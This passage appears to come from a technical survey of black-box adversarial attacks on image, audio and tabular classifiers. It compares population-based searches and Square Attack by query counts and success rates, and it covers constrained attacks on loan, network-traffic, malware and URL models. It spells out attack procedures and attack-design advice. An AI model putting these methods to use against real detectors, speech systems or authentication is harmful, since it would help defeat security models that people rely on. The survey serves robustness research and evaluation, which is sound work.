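| Full CMA (copied) | 0.8% | 630, 259 | 270, 143 | 219, 107 |

The median of 10 on VGG-16 is a single batch, so on at least half of the successful images, the starting noise fooled the network before the first search step. Natural evolution strategies start from the unaltered image and have to build up a perturbation first. Starting them from random low-resolution noise too would probably remove some of their disadvantage.

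The copied figures don't establish Roith and colleagues' conclusion that consensus-based optimisation also works better than CMA in this setting. The diagonal row comes from runs with 30 tiles and the full row from runs with 50. Both sets of runs used cross-entropy as the fitness, while Roith and colleagues used the margin. When Meunier and colleagues ran full CMA with a margin and 50 tiles, its success rate on Inception-v3 rose to 99.4% and its mean query count fell to 491. If every failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the mean is about 550 for that run and 560 for consensus-based optimisation. This difference is too small to rank the two methods, since they were tested on different samples of images.

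For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Roith and colleagues kept the same L∞ limit and raised the query limit to 100,000.

| Method | Inception-v3 failures | Inception-v3 mean, median | ResNet-50 mean, median | VGG-16 mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 1.7% | 10,164, 7,651 | 5,931, 5,305 | 4,662, 4,234 |
| Consensus hopping | 2.1% | 9,978, 7,651 | 6,018, 5,356 | 4,632, 4,234 |
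| Consensus-based optimisation | 3.5% | 14,478, 7,800 | 6,321, 3,730 | 3,591, 2,239 |
| Diagonal CMA (copied) | 6.0% | 6,768, 3,797 | not reported | not reported |
| Full CMA (copied) | 0% | 6,662, 4,692 | not reported | not reported |

On Inception-v3, consensus-based optimisation loses its advantage. It fails about twice as often as natural evolution strategies and needs 42% more queries on average when it succeeds. On VGG-16, it still has the lowest mean and median query counts. On ResNet-50, its median is 30% lower than that of natural evolution strategies, although its mean is slightly higher. Roith and colleagues describe it as the worst of their methods for targeted attacks on ImageNet, which is too harsh for VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

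A mean far above the median indicates that a few images take very many queries. The distribution of query counts on Inception-v3 fits this, as consensus-based optimisation finishes quickly more often than the other methods but takes longer on the hard images. Roith and colleagues say they have no full explanation. Besides the inward pull of averaging, one cause may be that coordinates stop changing once all candidates agree on them. They kept the settings from the easier experiments, so a different α or noise level might work better.

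In the copied CMA rows, untargeted attacks succeeded on nearly all images with either a full or a diagonal covariance matrix. In targeted attacks, the diagonal version failed on 6% of the 1,000 images, while the full version succeeded on all of them with almost the same mean. Changing several tiles together seems to matter most when few perturbations would succeed.

### The same reversal under L2

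The L2 experiments help identify what causes the reversal, because all of them were untargeted. The methods searched over low-frequency cosine waves with an L2 limit of 3.0 and at most 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, where that limit is six times the common one, consensus-based optimisation needed 193 queries on average, counting failures, and natural evolution strategies needed 314. On ImageNet, where the same limit allows about a seventh as much change per coordinate as on CIFAR-10, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 33.7% of images against ResNet-50, and natural evolution strategies succeeded on 91.8%. Against VGG-16, the figures were 38.8% and 96.4%.

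An untargeted attack can therefore be hard too, and the perturbation budget matters as much as the choice of target. Meunier and colleagues' L∞ results on Inception-v3 fit this pattern. With 50 tiles, full CMA's lead over the single-candidate Cauchy search grew from 1.9 percentage points at ε = 0.05 to 3.5 at 0.03 and 8.3 at 0.01.

The L2 results also show that counting queries only for successful attacks can be misleading. On Inception-v3, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on only 19.6% of images, presumably the easier ones, while natural evolution strategies succeeded on 68.7%. Consensus-based optimisation averaged fewer queries over its successes (1,175 against 3,418) but more over all images (8,243 against 5,443).

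Switching to noise in one cosine wave at a time raised success on Inception-v3 to 59.1%. The new noise also no longer shrank as the candidates approached c, and this could explain the improvement, rather than the use of single cosine waves. If so, consensus-based optimisation had been failing because it stopped exploring too early.

### Choosing an optimiser

When many perturbations within the norm limit would succeed, the attacker gains most from trying varied candidates with few queries. Consensus-based optimisation does this with scattered starting points and ten queries per step. When few perturbations would succeed, a broad first sample rarely contains one, so the attacker needs a method that keeps making small gains for thousands of queries. Natural evolution strategies and full CMA did better in this case, although full CMA is practical only with a reduced encoding.

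The attacker usually can't tell in advance which case applies to a given image, but can find out during the attack. The attacker could run consensus-based optimisation for a few hundred queries and, if that fails, use its fittest candidate as the starting centre for natural evolution strategies or CMA. In the untargeted test on Inception-v3, half of the successful attacks finished within 120 queries, so the first stage would be enough for many images. On the remaining images, it would add only a few hundred queries to an attack that may need thousands. A separate test would be needed to show whether the fittest candidate is a better starting point than the unaltered image.

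## Audio waveforms and tabular features

Population-based search works on any input that is a list of numbers, including a sound recording or a row of a table. The limit on the perturbation is harder to adapt to these inputs. Noise that is faint in one recording can drown out a quieter one under the same L∞ limit, and a small L2 change to a row of loan data can make it describe a loan that could not exist.

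### Samples and decibels

A digital recording stores the height of the sound wave at regular intervals, and each stored value is called a sample. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second contains 16,000 samples. The direct encoding gives each sample its own variable, so *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), which runs a natural evolution strategy on three seconds of speech, searches over 48,000 variables. About 9.4 seconds of speech has as many variables as a 224 × 224 colour image.

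*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) gives the valid range for an audio sample as −1 to 1. Sound files usually store samples as integers from −32,768 to 32,767, so one integer step is 1/32,768 on the −1 to 1 scale. Papers don't always state which scale they use. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) used an L∞ budget of 30 for gradient attacks and 160 for a query-based attack. These budgets would permit any change on the −1 to 1 scale, so they are presumably in integer steps, equivalent to about 0.0009 and 0.005 on that scale.

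Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its peak amplitude, and its level relative to the largest value a file can hold is:

> peak level = 20 log₁₀ ‖δ‖∞ dB

An L∞ norm of 0.01 is therefore −40 dB, and each further factor of ten subtracts 20 dB.

The L2 norm determines the signal-to-noise ratio, which Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, define as 10 log₁₀ of the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Power is the average squared sample, so the number of samples cancels:

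> SNR = 10 log₁₀ (‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²) = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) dB

Suppose a one-second clip has 16,000 samples with a root-mean-square value of 0.1, so its L2 norm is 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.65. Changing every sample by 0.01 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.265 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Changing only one sample by 0.01 keeps the perturbation's peak level at −40 dB but raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 62 dB.

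If the speaker is ten times quieter, changing every sample by 0.01 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, meaning the noise is as strong as the speech. An attacker can avoid this by setting the limit relative to the recording x. For a minimum ratio of 20 dB, the attacker sets the L2 limit to ‖x‖₂/10 and rescales candidates as under any other L2 limit. Zhan and colleagues describe a gradient attack from 2018 that limited the perturbation in decibels and ended with ratios of 15 to 45 dB.

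A fixed L2 budget is stricter on longer recordings, just as it is on larger images. The speaker-verification experiments used an L2 budget of 6,400 file steps. Spread evenly, this allows about 29 steps per sample over three seconds, almost the same as the L∞ budget of 30, but only 16 over ten seconds.

### Why equal norms can sound different

A perturbation that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 at every sample is an 8 kHz tone, the highest that a recording sampled at 16 kHz can represent, and many older adults would not hear it. If the sign changes every eight samples instead, the perturbation is a 1 kHz buzz, which people hear well. The two perturbations have the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and signal-to-noise ratio.

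Audibility also depends on what else is playing. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. Noise under a vowel may therefore go unnoticed, while the same noise in a pause between words stands out, even though its L2 and L∞ norms are the same in both places.

Zhan and colleagues describe a gradient attack that uses masking. It calculates hearing thresholds from the original recording, as MP3 compression does, and keeps the change at each frequency below the threshold. A population search could apply the same limit without extra queries, since the thresholds depend only on the original.

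### A genetic search on spoken commands

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) applied an early population search to audio in *Did you hear that?*. They attacked a small network that recognises one-second commands such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go". The network first converts the waveform into a summary of its frequencies. They considered that step an obstacle to computing gradients, and gave this as a reason for using a genetic algorithm.

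The algorithm uses the target word's score as the fitness. It resembles GenAttack, but the printed version does not preserve the best candidate from one generation to the next, so the best fitness can fall. The attack adds noise only to the eight least significant bits of a random subset of the 16-bit samples.

Those eight bits hold a number from 0 to 255, so rewriting them changes a sample by at most 255 steps. The implied L∞ limit is 255/32,768, or about 0.0078 (−42 dB). A sample can move further in one direction than the other, depending on its original low bits. If they hold 200, the sample can fall by 200 steps but rise by only 55. Even if every sample changed by 255 steps, the clip with a root-mean-square sample of 0.1 would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 dB. A clip with a tenth of that amplitude would have a ratio of about 2 dB.

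This limit assumes that mutation rewrites the low bits. If it instead adds a new eight-bit number to the stored sample each time, repeated mutations can change the sample by more than 255 steps. Measuring the finished clips would show whether the limit holds.

Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to get each clip misclassified as each of the other nine words. Within 500 generations, 87% of the 4,500 attacks reached the target. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. The median attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer, but the paper gives no query counts.

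In the listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 successful adversarial clips. They chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the target word for 0.6% and some other word for 9.4%. The 89% is a share of labels, although the paper describes it as a share of participants.

The test shows that the noise seldom made people hear the target word. It does not show that the noise was inaudible, because participants named the word but did not report whether they heard noise. They also did not label any unaltered clips, so some of the roughly 10% who chose another word may have heard a recording that was unclear before the noise was added.

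### From a class score to a sentence

A transcription system has no fixed list of classes, because its output can be any text. Evaluators commonly measure its errors by the word error rate:

> WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. Transcribing "turn on the light" as "turn on the night" gives a rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% because the number of inserted words has no limit.

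An attacker can use the number of transcription errors as fitness, but most small perturbations leave the transcript unchanged, so many candidates tie. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers use to train some speech systems, is a smoother choice. Such a system assigns probabilities to every letter and to a blank symbol many times a second. The decoder then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks to produce the text. The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the letter and blank sequences that reduce to it.

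Suppose there are two time steps and the target text is "a". At the first step, the letter has probability 0.3 and the blank has 0.6. At the second, the letter has 0.2 and the blank has 0.7. Three sequences reduce to "a": the letter twice, the letter then a blank, and a blank then the letter. Their probabilities sum to 0.06 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.39, so the loss is −log 0.39, or 0.94. If another candidate raises the letter's probability at the first step to 0.35 and lowers the blank's to 0.55, the sum rises to 0.425 and the loss falls to 0.86.

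A decoder that picks the most likely symbol at each step outputs only blanks for both candidates, so both have the same error count. For the second candidate, the text "a" is now more likely than the empty text, 0.425 against 0.385, but the decoder still prints nothing, so the attacker still has to check the transcript.

*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) used the negative of this loss as the fitness function to attack DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. The attack needs the network's output logits at every time step, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

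The attack starts with a genetic algorithm that raises the mutation probability when the best score stalls, whereas GenAttack lowers it. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target phrase, the attack switches to estimating the gradient by changing one audio sample at a time. A full estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, so the attack tests only 100 random samples per generation.

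To make the noise less audible, Taori and colleagues filtered each mutation to keep only frequencies above 7 kHz. Crossover can partly undo this filtering. If a child takes each sample at random from one of two parents with unrelated noise, the switching spreads about half of the noise's power evenly over all frequencies. Swapping longer stretches of sound would avoid most of this spreading.

Taori and colleagues tested their attack on 100 recordings, each with a random two-word target. The attack produced the exact phrase within 3,000 generations in 35% of cases, and the final transcripts were an average of 2.3 character edits from the target. They report 89.25% similarity to the target, but they divide the number of edits by the length of the original transcript, not the target. For a ten-letter target, 2.3 edits would equal nearly a quarter of its length.

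The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. That sounds almost identical, but it corresponds to a fairly low signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of ρ gives:

> SNR = 10 log₁₀ (ρ² / (1 − ρ²)) dB

The ratio is about 9 dB for a correlation of ρ = 0.946, about 14 dB for 0.98, and 27 dB for 0.999.

### Searching with two objectives

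An attacker who sees only the transcribed text cannot use class scores or the CTC loss. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) handles this case by ranking candidates by the edit distance between transcripts and the acoustic distance from the original. The acoustic distance compares short slices of the two recordings on a frequency scale modelled on hearing.

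The search used Pareto dominance to compare candidates, rather than combining the two objectives into one fitness with a size penalty. Candidate a dominates candidate b if a is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

Suppose candidate A causes three word errors at an acoustic distance of 10, B causes three at a distance of 14, and C causes five at a distance of 20. A dominates B because it causes as many errors with a smaller change. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so both are on the front. NSGA-II, one of the algorithms that Khare and colleagues tested, keeps the candidates on the front first. Among equally ranked candidates, it selects those in sparsely populated regions, so that the survivors cover the whole range of trade-offs.

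The untargeted attacks raised the average error of the speech system DeepSpeech from 0.5 to 5.4 with a simpler multi-objective algorithm and to 3.7 with NSGA-II. The error of Kaldi, another speech system, rose from 1.0 to 3.9 with the simpler algorithm and to 4.68 with NSGA-II, so neither algorithm was consistently better. The paper calls these figures word error rates, but they appear to be numbers of wrong words per clip, since it gives the gap between an original and an unrelated target as about five to six. In targeted attacks with NSGA-II, the final transcripts were 1.5 words from the target on DeepSpeech and 3.33 on Kaldi.

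Khare and colleagues set no norm limit. The average correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 imply signal-to-noise ratios of about 12 to 14 dB. The 27 participants in their listening test could not tell original clips from adversarial ones, guessing correctly half the time. But when asked directly whether a clip sounded altered, 27% said they heard ticks in the background.

### Waveform search on a current system

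More recent speech systems are also easy to disrupt if the attacker is willing to distort the sound badly. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) attacked the smallest version of Whisper, a widely used transcription model, using 100 spoken sentences. They ran a multi-objective search for recordings that changed the transcript but stayed close to the original sound. The search relied only on the model's text output and was limited to 10,000 queries.

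They ran this search on two encodings. One mixes the waveform directly with random noise. The other changes the inputs of a speech synthesiser that produces the audio, with one variable for each speech sound. For comparison, they also ran a gradient attack on the waveform. Ten people rated the sound quality of ten clips per method.

| Method | Transcripts changed | Sound quality, 1 to 5 | Average queries |
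|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | not applicable | 4.92 | not applicable |
| Search on the waveform | 99% | 1.24 | 7,039 |
| Search on the synthesiser's inputs | 98% | 4.81 | 5,067 |
| Gradient attack on the waveform | 100% | 3.73 | 200 |

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the choice of search space matters more than the algorithm. The gradient attack complicates this conclusion, because it also changed the waveform, yet its audio sounded far better than the waveform search's. Much less damaging perturbations therefore exist, but the search did not find them. This may be partly because it begins with mixing weights spread between 0 and 1, so if the noise is as loud as the speech, the first candidates have a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 dB. There was also no norm limit to keep the candidates close to the original.

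Like images from a generative model, the synthesiser's altered recordings may no longer match their original labels. Whisper transcribed one altered recording of "season" as "Caesar", which would be correct if the synthesiser had changed the pronunciation to "Caesar". The participants rated how clear and coherent each clip was but didn't write down the words they heard, so their ratings can't rule this out.

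### Scaling a table

Each column in a table has its own unit, so an L2 limit is meaningful only after the features are scaled. For a loan applicant who is 40 years old and earns $50,000, an L2 limit of 20 on the raw numbers would let the attacker change the age by 20 years or the income by only $20. Measuring income in thousands of dollars would allow a change of $20,000 under the same limit.

The usual way to scale tabular features maps each column's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. If ages span 80 years and incomes span $200,000, a limit of 0.1 allows a change of 8 years or $20,000. But if one person's income widens the income range to $1,000,000, the same limit allows a change of $100,000 for everyone. Dividing each column by its standard deviation instead makes the limit less sensitive to a single extreme value, but still treats one standard deviation of age as equal to one of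 income.

Categories need a different encoding, such as one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column containing 1 if the row belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) prepared eleven datasets this way and scaled the numerical columns to between 0 and 1. Changing "single" to "married" changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. An L2 limit below √2 therefore rules out every change of category, but it can still allow meaningless mixtures such as 0.7 single and 0.3 married.

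### Which rows are possible

An altered image is still an image, but an altered row may describe nothing real. A number of bank accounts must be a whole number. Some features are immutable, meaning that the attacker can't change them, such as a value that the lender assigns. Other features are linked. In one loan dataset, the monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

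> I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attacker lowers the amount to $9,000, the instalment must fall to $298.93.

Immutable features are the simplest to handle, because the attacker can leave them out of the search. For the other rules there are several options:

- Repair replaces an invalid value with a valid one, for example by rounding a count or recalculating the instalment. The repaired row may exceed the norm limit or no longer fool the model, so the attacker has to check it again.
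- A penalty lowers the fitness in proportion to the violation. The search can then pass through invalid rows on the way to valid ones, but it may also end on an invalid row.
- Rejection discards every invalid candidate. It uses no queries, because the attacker can check the rules without the model, but it fails when a rule requires an exact value. A random instalment between $0 and $1,000, in whole cents, has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of being right.

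*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for turning rules into penalties. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and the rule a = b becomes |a − b|. If two rules must both hold, the penalty is the sum of their penalties, and if either is enough, it is the smaller of the two. Leaving the instalment at $332.14 for the $9,000 loan gives a penalty of 33.21. The units matter here too, since an error of $33 would outweigh an error of one bank account unless the attacker scales the penalties.

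A row can also satisfy every rule and still be a statistical outlier. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) explains that attacks often produce such outliers because norm limits ignore the correlations between features. One measure He and colleagues use to detect them is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), where δ is the change to the row and V is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 has the same L2 norm, 1.41, as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

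### MoEvA2

Simonetto and colleagues built the validity rules into a population search called MoEvA2. It minimises three numbers and keeps them separate:

> g₁ = the model's score for the row's original class
>
> g₂ = the L2 distance from the original row
>
> g₃ = the sum of the penalties for broken rules

An attack succeeds if g₁ is below the model's decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is 0. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.2 and the population contains these rows:

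| Row | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.12 | 5 |

P and Q are adversarial examples, and P dominates Q. R breaks a rule, but P doesn't dominate it, so R stays on the front and can pass on its low score. The original row also stays on the front, since any change increases the distance from it. Dominance is therefore a weak filter. If the three numbers were independent, one row would dominate another with probability 1/8. With a single fitness value, it would beat the other row with probability 1/2.

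The search starts with identical copies of the original, which already satisfy all the rules. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with random rows. Crossover exchanges a block of features between two parents, and mutation changes only mutable features and keeps each one within its range. The algorithm then keeps the best fronts and fills any remaining places with rows that spread the population across the three objectives.

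MoEvA2 was tested on credit requests (LCLD), network traffic (CTU-13), program files (Malware) and web addresses (URL). Only rows that satisfied every rule and the L2 limit counted as successes.

| Data | L2 limit | Generations | Success, neural network | Success, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.2 | 100 | 97.48% | 41.51% |
| CTU-13 | 4 | 1,000 | 100% | 5.41% |
| Malware | 0.2 | 100 | not tested | 39.30% |
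| URL | 0.2 | 100 | not tested | 31.89% |

A standard gradient attack that ignored the rules fooled the CTU-13 network on every row but never produced a valid row. Adding penalties to the attack raised its valid successes to 9.85% on LCLD but left them at zero on CTU-13. On Malware, the objectives conflicted. For every file, MoEvA2 found a version that fooled the forest and a version that satisfied the rules and the limit, but it found a single version that did both for only 39.30% of files.

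For program files, a norm does not show whether the altered file still works.

The attack's lower success rates against random forests may reflect a harder search rather than greater robustness. A forest's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its decision trees, so small mutations often leave g₁ unchanged. Success also depends on the number of generations: on the CTU-13 network, it was 12.92% after 100 and 99.48% after 500, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 would have thought the network robust.

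The L2 limit of 0.2 on three of the four datasets also prevents the attack from changing any yes-or-no feature. Features are scaled to between 0 and 1, so changing one yes-or-no feature already moves the input a distance of 1. The limit of 4 on CTU-13 allows up to 16 such changes.

Simonetto and colleagues propose a defence that adds yes-or-no features calculated from pairs of existing features, and requires the attacker to keep them consistent. With this defence, the attack's success rate on the LCLD network fell from 97.48% to 80.43%. But if a change to the original features flips an added one, that flip alone exceeds the distance limit of 0.2. Some of the protection may therefore come from counting the added features in the distance, and an attacker who only had to keep the original features within the limit might succeed more often.

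### Later tabular benchmarks

The later Constrained Adaptive Attack runs a gradient attack that satisfies the rules, then uses MoEvA2's search on the rows where the gradient attack failed. *TabularBench* (2024) applied the combined attack to more than 200 models in five use cases.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These models learn from many synthetic tables and then classify new rows by reading labelled examples, without further training. The distance budget was 0.5. The table gives the percentage of rows from the attacked class that each model still classified correctly. STG is a neural network, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

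| Model | LCLD: unaltered, gradient, with search | URL: unaltered, gradient, with search |
|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0, 56.1, 52.6 | 93.3, 71.5, 56.9 |
| Random forest | 64.6, not applicable, 27.5 | 95.9, not applicable, 48.3 |
| XGBoost | 67.9, not applicable, 10.3 | 97.4, not applicable, 16.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7, 22.4, 9.0 | 97.1, 47.6, 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6, 18.5, 10.2 | 96.7, 82.9, 20.2 |

The population search makes the largest difference for TabICL on the URL data, where adding it to the gradient attack lowers robust accuracy from 82.9% to 20.2%. For the tree models, which have no usable gradient, the search is the only part of the attack that applies.

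Even these figures may be too high. On the URL data, Djilani and colleagues found that raising the search from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the robust accuracy of both TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Doubling the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made almost no difference on LCLD or URL. In this range, the validity rules and search length seem to restrict the attack more than the distance limit does.

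## Measured efficiency and what it says about robustness

The two success rates given earlier for SimBA-DCT on Inception-v3, 97.8% and 86.9%, came from tests without a norm limit. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) accepted only perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 5 and reported 64.5% for SimBA-DCT. The limit probably explains much of the gap.

### What a result depends on

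To compare two attacks, a reader needs to know the norm and its limit, the query limit, whether the attacks were targeted, which model and images they ran on, and whether the average number of queries includes failed attacks. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) complain that many papers compare attacks that use different norms or different kinds of access to the model.

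The choice of model can change the query count more than the choice of attack does. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues used an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also reports that images far from the model's decision boundary took more queries under a range of attacks.

Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 95% of 200 images, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or about 1.5 percentage points. A second attack that succeeds on 97% of another 200 images may be no better.

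### Averages over successes

Papers usually average queries over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds on just the easiest images looks fast. This effect is known as survivor bias. Roith and colleagues give an extreme example in their one-pixel attacks on Inception-v3, which allowed up to 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 images. The Cauchy search in the table keeps one candidate and occasionally makes very large jumps.

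| Method | Success | Mean queries, successes | Median queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy search, one candidate | 4.3% | 31.8 | 28 | 9,571 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 1,131 | 260 | 9,325 |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 1,367 | 503 | 9,378 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 2.5% | 1,543 | 1,225 | 9,835 |

By the mean over successes, the Cauchy search is 36 times as efficient as consensus-based optimisation. The last column charges every failure the full query limit Q. If s is the success rate and q the mean over successes, then:

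> mean over all images = s·q + (1 − s)·Q

For the Cauchy search, this is 0.043 × 31.8 + 0.957 × 10,000 = 9,571, slightly more than for consensus-based optimisation. But when successes are this rare, the figure mostly reflects the failure rate, and it would be about ten times as large with a limit of 100,000.

The number of images solved within a given number of queries is more informative, and the table allows an estimate. The Cauchy search's 43 successes took a mean of 31.8 queries, so at most a tenth of them can have taken 318 or more, and at least 39 must have taken fewer. Consensus-based optimisation had solved about 38 images by query 260, its median. At a limit of about 300 queries, the two methods are therefore roughly level, and the 36-fold advantage has disappeared. After that, the Cauchy search solves at most four more images, while consensus-based optimisation solves about 37 more.

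Another remedy is to compare query counts only on images where every attack succeeded. In L2 tests on Inception-v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries per success and their own attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images and their attack on 7.1%. On the images where both attacks and a third one succeeded, their attack averaged fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, 352 compared with 647.

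### Is a population needed?

In the one-pixel test, the population methods that kept their candidates solved images that the single-candidate Cauchy search never solved. One likely reason is the Cauchy search's step size. If it follows the rule that Meunier and colleagues used, 40 failures in a row divide the step size by about 1,000, which makes most steps too small to reach another pixel. Restarting the search every 300 queries would give it 33 fresh starts within the same limit. Without testing these restarts, the experiment can't separate the benefit of a population from that of many starting points.

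A search that keeps a single candidate does much better with low-resolution noise. Roith and colleagues compared their untargeted results for consensus-based optimisation with those that Meunier and colleagues published for a Cauchy search of this kind at the same L∞ limit of 0.05. On VGG-16, the Cauchy search averaged 67 queries per success and consensus-based optimisation averaged 140. On ResNet-50, the averages were 218 and 250, but the Cauchy search failed slightly more often, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries brings both averages to just under 260. The Cauchy search did poorly in targeted attacks, as Meunier and colleagues had expected. They reasoned that fast random exploration works well in untargeted attacks, while targeted ones need a separate step size for each variable.

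Dong and colleagues instead value populations because varied candidates can expose different weaknesses of a system. A test that stops at the first adversarial example does not measure this benefit.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack also keeps a single candidate, and its strength comes from the changes it tries on that candidate.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, set each colour channel of the perturbation to +ε or −ε at random.
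2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, draw a sign and set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
4. Clip to the valid pixel range and query the model.
5. Keep the change if the margin has risen. Stop if the model now errs, and otherwise return to step 2.

Except for the effect of clipping, every candidate is a corner of the L∞ cube, as in the two-valued encoding. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, which on a 224 × 224 image takes them from 50 pixels wide at the start to 3 pixels wide after 8,000 queries.

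The argument for squares is based on the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies small filters to patches of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole patch. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 patches. A 3 × 12 rectangle has the same area but contains only 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most patches.

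They then tested each design choice on ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Every version of the attack fooled the model on all 1,000 images, so survivor bias can't affect the averages.

| Pixels changed | Signs drawn | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | For every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Once per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | For every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
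| Rectangle | Once per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Once per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Once per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing uniform squares instead of scattered pixels with separate signs cuts the mean number of queries from 401 to 73. Most of that gain comes from changing neighbouring pixels together. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles need only 20 more queries than squares.

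In the L2 version of Square Attack, all pixels share one budget, so the attack strengthens the perturbation in one place by removing it from another. At each step it picks two random windows of the image, sets the perturbation in the first to zero, and strengthens it in the second, rather than rescaling the whole perturbation. If the two windows have L2 norms of 0.3 and 0.4 in some colour channel, the second window ends up with a norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the total norm does not change. The attack also adds a new pattern to the second window, with two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, because successful L2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes in a few pixels. If clipping to the pixel range has left some of the L2 budget unused, the next step can use it.

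With an L2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries, the L2 version failed on 7.1% of images for Inception-v3, 0.7% for ResNet-50 and 0.8% for VGG-16. The L∞ version failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for the other two. It needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the images.

### Squares as variables and as mutations

Roith and colleagues tried two ways of using squares in a population-based search. In the first, each candidate encodes the widths and positions of 50 squares, for a total of 150 variables. In the second, each candidate is a full image perturbation, and mutation adds a random square to it. The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Roith and colleagues copied the Square Attack row from the original Square Attack paper.

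| Method | Failures | Mean queries, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, encoded squares | 29.6% | 3,267 |
| Consensus-based optimisation, encoded squares | 20.9% | 380 |
| Consensus-based optimisation, squares as mutations | 1.2% | 227 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 |

The encoding has very few variables, yet it gave much worse results than a search over all pixels. One reason may be that it fixes the squares' colours at the start, so the search can move and resize a square but can't reverse its sign. Square Attack draws new signs at every step.

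Failures fell from 20.9% to 1.2% when squares were used as mutations. The improvement can't be credited to the squares alone, because the population was also cut from 50 to 10, the consensus point followed the fittest candidates more closely, and the noise no longer shrank as the candidates converged. Still, the smaller population did far better with a suitable mutation, and it nearly matched a search with no population. Changing one wave at a time had also brought a large gain in the cosine-wave experiments.

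Roith and colleagues also tested whether the candidates benefit from sharing information. When they switched off the pull towards the consensus point, the attack needed more queries on average over 50 images. But fitness affects the candidates only through that pull, so without it each candidate accumulates random squares whether they help or not. The test therefore shows that selection helps, but Square Attack also uses selection. A fairer comparison would be with ten independent copies of Square Attack, each given a tenth of the queries.

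### QuEry Attack

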